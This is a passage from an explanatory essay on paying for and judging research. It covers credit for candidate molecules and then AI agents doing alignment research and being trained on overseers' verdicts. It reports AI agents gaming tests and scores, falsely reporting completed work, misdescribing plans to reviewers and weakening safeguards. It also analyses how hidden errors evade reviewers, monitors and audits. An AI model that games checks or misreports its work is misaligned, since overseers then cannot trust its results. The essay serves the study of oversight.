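| Proposing the molecule, in a set of 10,000 | 1 to 99 | 3.3 |
| Filtering | 1 to 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Ranking in the top half | 1 to 4 | 0.6 |
| First test | 4.5 to 1 | 4.2 |
| Confirmation by a different method | 81 to 1 | 4.2 |

If one company did the proposing, filtering and ranking, it gets about 49% of the credit for this molecule, and the testers share the other 51%. The set's size affects the credit because it changes the base rate, the fraction of molecules in the set that are real. If the system had needed 100,000 molecules to include the same 100 real ones, proposing this one would have earned no credit, because the base rate would have been no higher than the ordinary library's.

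A confirmation that repeats the first test's mistakes earns almost no credit. The ranking can also lose credit. If only 8% of the candidates in the bottom half are real, the ranker loses 0.9 doublings of credit when one from that half succeeds, because the candidate's low rank was a reason not to test it.

Earlier work changes the starting point. Suppose a published paper had already given this molecule a 10% chance, and the AI system's work raised that to the same 20%. The paper's authors would get 6.8 doublings, and the company's share would fall from 8.0 to 1.2.

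Failed tests earn credit under the same scheme. In the earlier family of 40 molecules with a shared core, each failure roughly halved the odds that the core works, and after five the laboratory skipped the rest. The testers should get five units of credit, the same as for doubling the odds five times. A sixth failure would earn much less, because the laboratory had already decided to stop.

These numbers divide credit for evidence, not for originality or the value of the discovery. They are only as accurate as the success rates used to calculate them, which should come from audits rather than the proposer's own claims. They also shouldn't determine technicians' pay, because technicians do the same work whether a molecule passes or fails.

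### What each payment rule encourages

Paying for every candidate rewards volume. At $10 each, the proposer in the running example earns $100,000. It would earn $1 million if it added 90,000 useless molecules, but the laboratory would have the same 100 real molecules in a set ten times as large.

Paying only for confirmed hits stops this but discourages risky ideas. In the earlier example, the long shot, with a 1% chance of $1 million, was worth more to the laboratory on average than the safer molecule, with a 14% chance of $50,000. If every confirmed hit earns a flat $20,000, the proposer can expect $2,800 from the safer molecule and only $200 from the long shot. If a serious proposal costs $1,000 to prepare, proposers have no financial reason to prepare the long shot.

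The laboratory could instead pay 20% of a hit's value, which raises the expected payment for the long shot to $2,000. A small proposer might still go broke, since 100 such attempts have a 37% chance of producing no hits. The laboratory could share that risk by paying an advance for a limited number of proposals, which would avoid rewarding proposers for submitting more.

The laboratory can also ask proposers for the probability that a molecule will work, and pay them according to how much their estimate improves on the base rate. Suppose it pays $1,000 for each doubling of the probability given to the actual outcome, relative to a base rate of 1%. A proposer who gives a molecule a 20% chance earns about $4,300 if it works. If it fails, the proposer loses about $310, because it gave failure an 80% chance when the base rate for failure is 99%. On average, a proposer who states 20% earns about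 $620 if the true chance is 20%, but loses about $260 if the true chance is 1%. A proposer who states 1% earns nothing, however many molecules it submits.

This rule can only score candidates that are tested, so some candidates have to be chosen for testing at random, or proposers will exaggerate wherever they expect no check. Proposers also have to be able to cover their losses. The laboratory can deduct these losses from the advance, so that a small group doesn't need a deposit to submit an idea.

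## Judging AI-generated AI research and training on the verdicts

A payment rule affects what people choose to propose. When the proposer is an AI system, its developer can also train it on the overseer's verdicts, which then change the system that produces the next candidates. This matters most in research on AI itself, where a candidate may be a new training method or a test of a model's honesty, and the same company may build the proposer and judge its work.

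AI agents already do a good deal of this research. OpenAI published estimates of its own agents' success rates on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase may not be due to ability alone.

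The rate also depends on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An overseer can treat these rates as base rates. If every failure looks like finished work, and a check passes 90% of good results and 5% of bad ones, about one in 70 accepted results would be wrong for monitoring, compared with one in seven for the serving code.

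AI models sometimes submit failed work that looks finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations of two earlier models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of attempts.

### Research that an experiment or a proof can judge

One of Joe Carlsmith's essays on the alignment problem (how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, a single number measures success, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary empirical science, researchers have to interpret their results, but an interpretation usually leads to predictions they can test with another experiment. In mathematics, people can check the proof. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and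 much of the strategy for making AI safe, people reach a view by thinking and arguing but never get to see the correct answer.

Carlsmith expects empirical and formal research to be safer to automate, mainly because people are better at judging it. Physicists and biologists have often come to agree on which results were right, while philosophers have disagreed about some questions for centuries. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problems in empirical research, since the same problems hold back automated work on drugs and software.

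An overseer usually has some evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work but may have little evidence that an AI system is, so the AI system's results need stronger checks. Experiments and proofs are stronger checks than arguments. Once empirical research is automated, Carlsmith would use it to improve supervision of conceptual research, for example by running many experiments on which kinds of AI assistance help people judge difficult work correctly.

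Even a programme of only experiments ends with a judgement, because somebody has to combine the results into an estimate of how safe a system is. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this step could go badly wrong even if no AI system is sabotaging the research. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten assume that the model can't tell it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that it can and behaves well as a result, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%.

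Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. That mistake put nobody in danger, but a company that wrongly believes its model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

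### Who decides what counts as misalignment

There is also an objection to treating alignment tests as ordinary experiments, which is that someone must define misalignment before anyone can test for it. A benchmark can count how often a model gives up a true answer because the user disagrees, but its designers must first decide whether softening or omitting the answer also counts. More experiments of the same kind can't settle this, because each one already relies on a definition. If the definition is wrong, the score can improve while the behaviour that matters stays the same.

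A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that progress in AI's abilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, and that developers can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment, by contrast, ultimately depends on human judgement, which the reader notes may be faulty.

Carlsmith's distinction still holds despite the objection, because deciding which behaviours are dangerous is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build AI researchers as good as the best human experts without major conceptual advances. But the objection does mean that a good score shows only that a method improved behaviour by somebody's definition, and an overseer should read that definition before accepting the result.

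### A trial on supervising a stronger model

Two trials in 2026 gave AI agents an alignment problem and scored their results automatically. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

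A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

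That score probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit as often as they liked, so the test results guided their search. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as keeping the luckiest of many runs or exploiting accidental patterns in the data. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

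The results transferred unevenly. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, though the team suspects its own set-up was part of the reason.

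Wen and colleagues found the ideas much quicker to understand and verify than they would have been to invent. This fits Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than producing it, though Leike was on the team.

### A trial on ten kinds of bad behaviour

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger trial with better safeguards. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would reduce the failure in a small model. The table shows how far the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

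| Failure | What the benchmarks count | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling doubt | 39% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
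| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the output | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |

Each percentage is a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is hard to succeed by improving only one. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

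These gains transferred better than those in the first trial. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri, an audit that simulates situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, showed an improvement in almost every case. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

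The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the highest score has probably benefited from noise.

In an early test on a more powerful model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

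Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. In the others, it broke the rules about training data or misdescribed a plan to the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from a detected case, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and says the methods "largely" preserve the models' abilities, which is a fairer description. Both versions warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

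### What a system learns from verdicts

In these trials the agents searched for high scores but were not trained on them. Training a system on an overseer's verdicts makes it produce more of whatever passes the overseer's check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will then mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose 60% of a system's research reports are correct, 35% contain obvious errors and 5% contain hidden errors. A reviewer accepts 80% of the correct reports, 10% of those with obvious errors and 95% of those with hidden errors. A report with a hidden error can be more likely to be accepted than a correct one if the error makes the result look cleaner than honest data would. In each round of training, the share of each kind of report grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the reviewer accepts it.

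| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 56% |
| 1 | 85% | 6% | 8% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 82% |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 85% |
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 72% | 91% |

The first two rounds help because they remove most of the obvious errors. After that, the reports get worse while the acceptance rate keeps rising, so an overseer who watches only the acceptance rate will think the system is still improving.

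The outcome depends on the gap between the reviewer's 80% and 95% acceptance rates. If the reviewer accepted correct reports and hidden errors equally often, hidden errors would level off at about 8% of reports, and training would have done much more good than harm. This simple model may be too optimistic, because it only changes how often the system makes its existing errors, and real training can produce new ones.

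AI agents may also look for information about the check itself. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents involved in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their work was scored.

### Making hidden errors pay less

An overseer can reverse the trend in the table by making sure that hidden errors earn a reward less often than correct work.

The most direct way is to reward only confirmed results. If a confirmation test passes 90% of correct reports and half of the reports with hidden errors, correct work earns a reward 72% of the time and work with hidden errors about 48% of the time. In the first trial, the method that scored 0.78 would have earned a reward based on its score, but not if the reward had depended on the production test. Confirmation requires an extra test for every accepted result and leaves fewer rewards to learn from. Each training run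 in the second trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU, so repeating it took little compute, but confirming a method on a frontier model takes far more.

Delaying the reward allows more time to discover errors. But Carlsmith notes that training on long-delayed outcomes is slow and yields few data points. If each result takes six months to judge, the system gets two rounds of feedback a year. Neither trial tested delayed rewards. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about releasing an unsafe model also applies fully here, because the first evidence of an error might be the harm it causes.

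The evidence for withheld checks is stronger, and comes from the ten failures in the second trial. Somebody has to build each check, ideally from a different source than the training benchmarks. Wen and colleagues found that some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also passed a harder test built from similar data. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed Petri as a separate final test. The operating system kept the agents from accessing the hidden data. This was a sensible precaution, since EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

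Critiques by a second model are cheap enough to apply to everything. An agent in the second trial cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Before any training run, one monitor checked the code for forbidden data and another compared it with a written description that the agent could not change afterwards. But the monitors and the agents all used Claude Opus 4.8, so they may miss the same errors. If the critic's approval is also used as a reward, the system will also learn to satisfy the critic. An overseer should therefore keep testing the critic on reports with known errors.

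Expert audits take the most work per report, but auditing a random sample can be enough. Suppose auditors catch 90% of the hidden errors in the reports they read and never reject correct work. Auditing one accepted report in ten lowers the acceptance rate for reports with hidden errors from 95% to 86%, so their share still grows, but more slowly. Auditing one in five lowers the rate to 78%, just below the 80% for correct work, so their share starts to shrink. For 1,000 reports from the untrained system, this would require about 112 audits. At a day and a half each, the time First Proof's referees needed per solution, the audits would take about 170 days of expert time. A larger penalty for failing an audit would reduce the number needed.

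The calculation assumes that experts can recognise the errors when they look closely, which is doubtful for conceptual research. If they can't, an overseer can still use their opinions to decide which reports to read or discuss, but should not train the system on those opinions. The system will then improve more slowly at conceptual work, but it won't learn to persuade experts of false claims.
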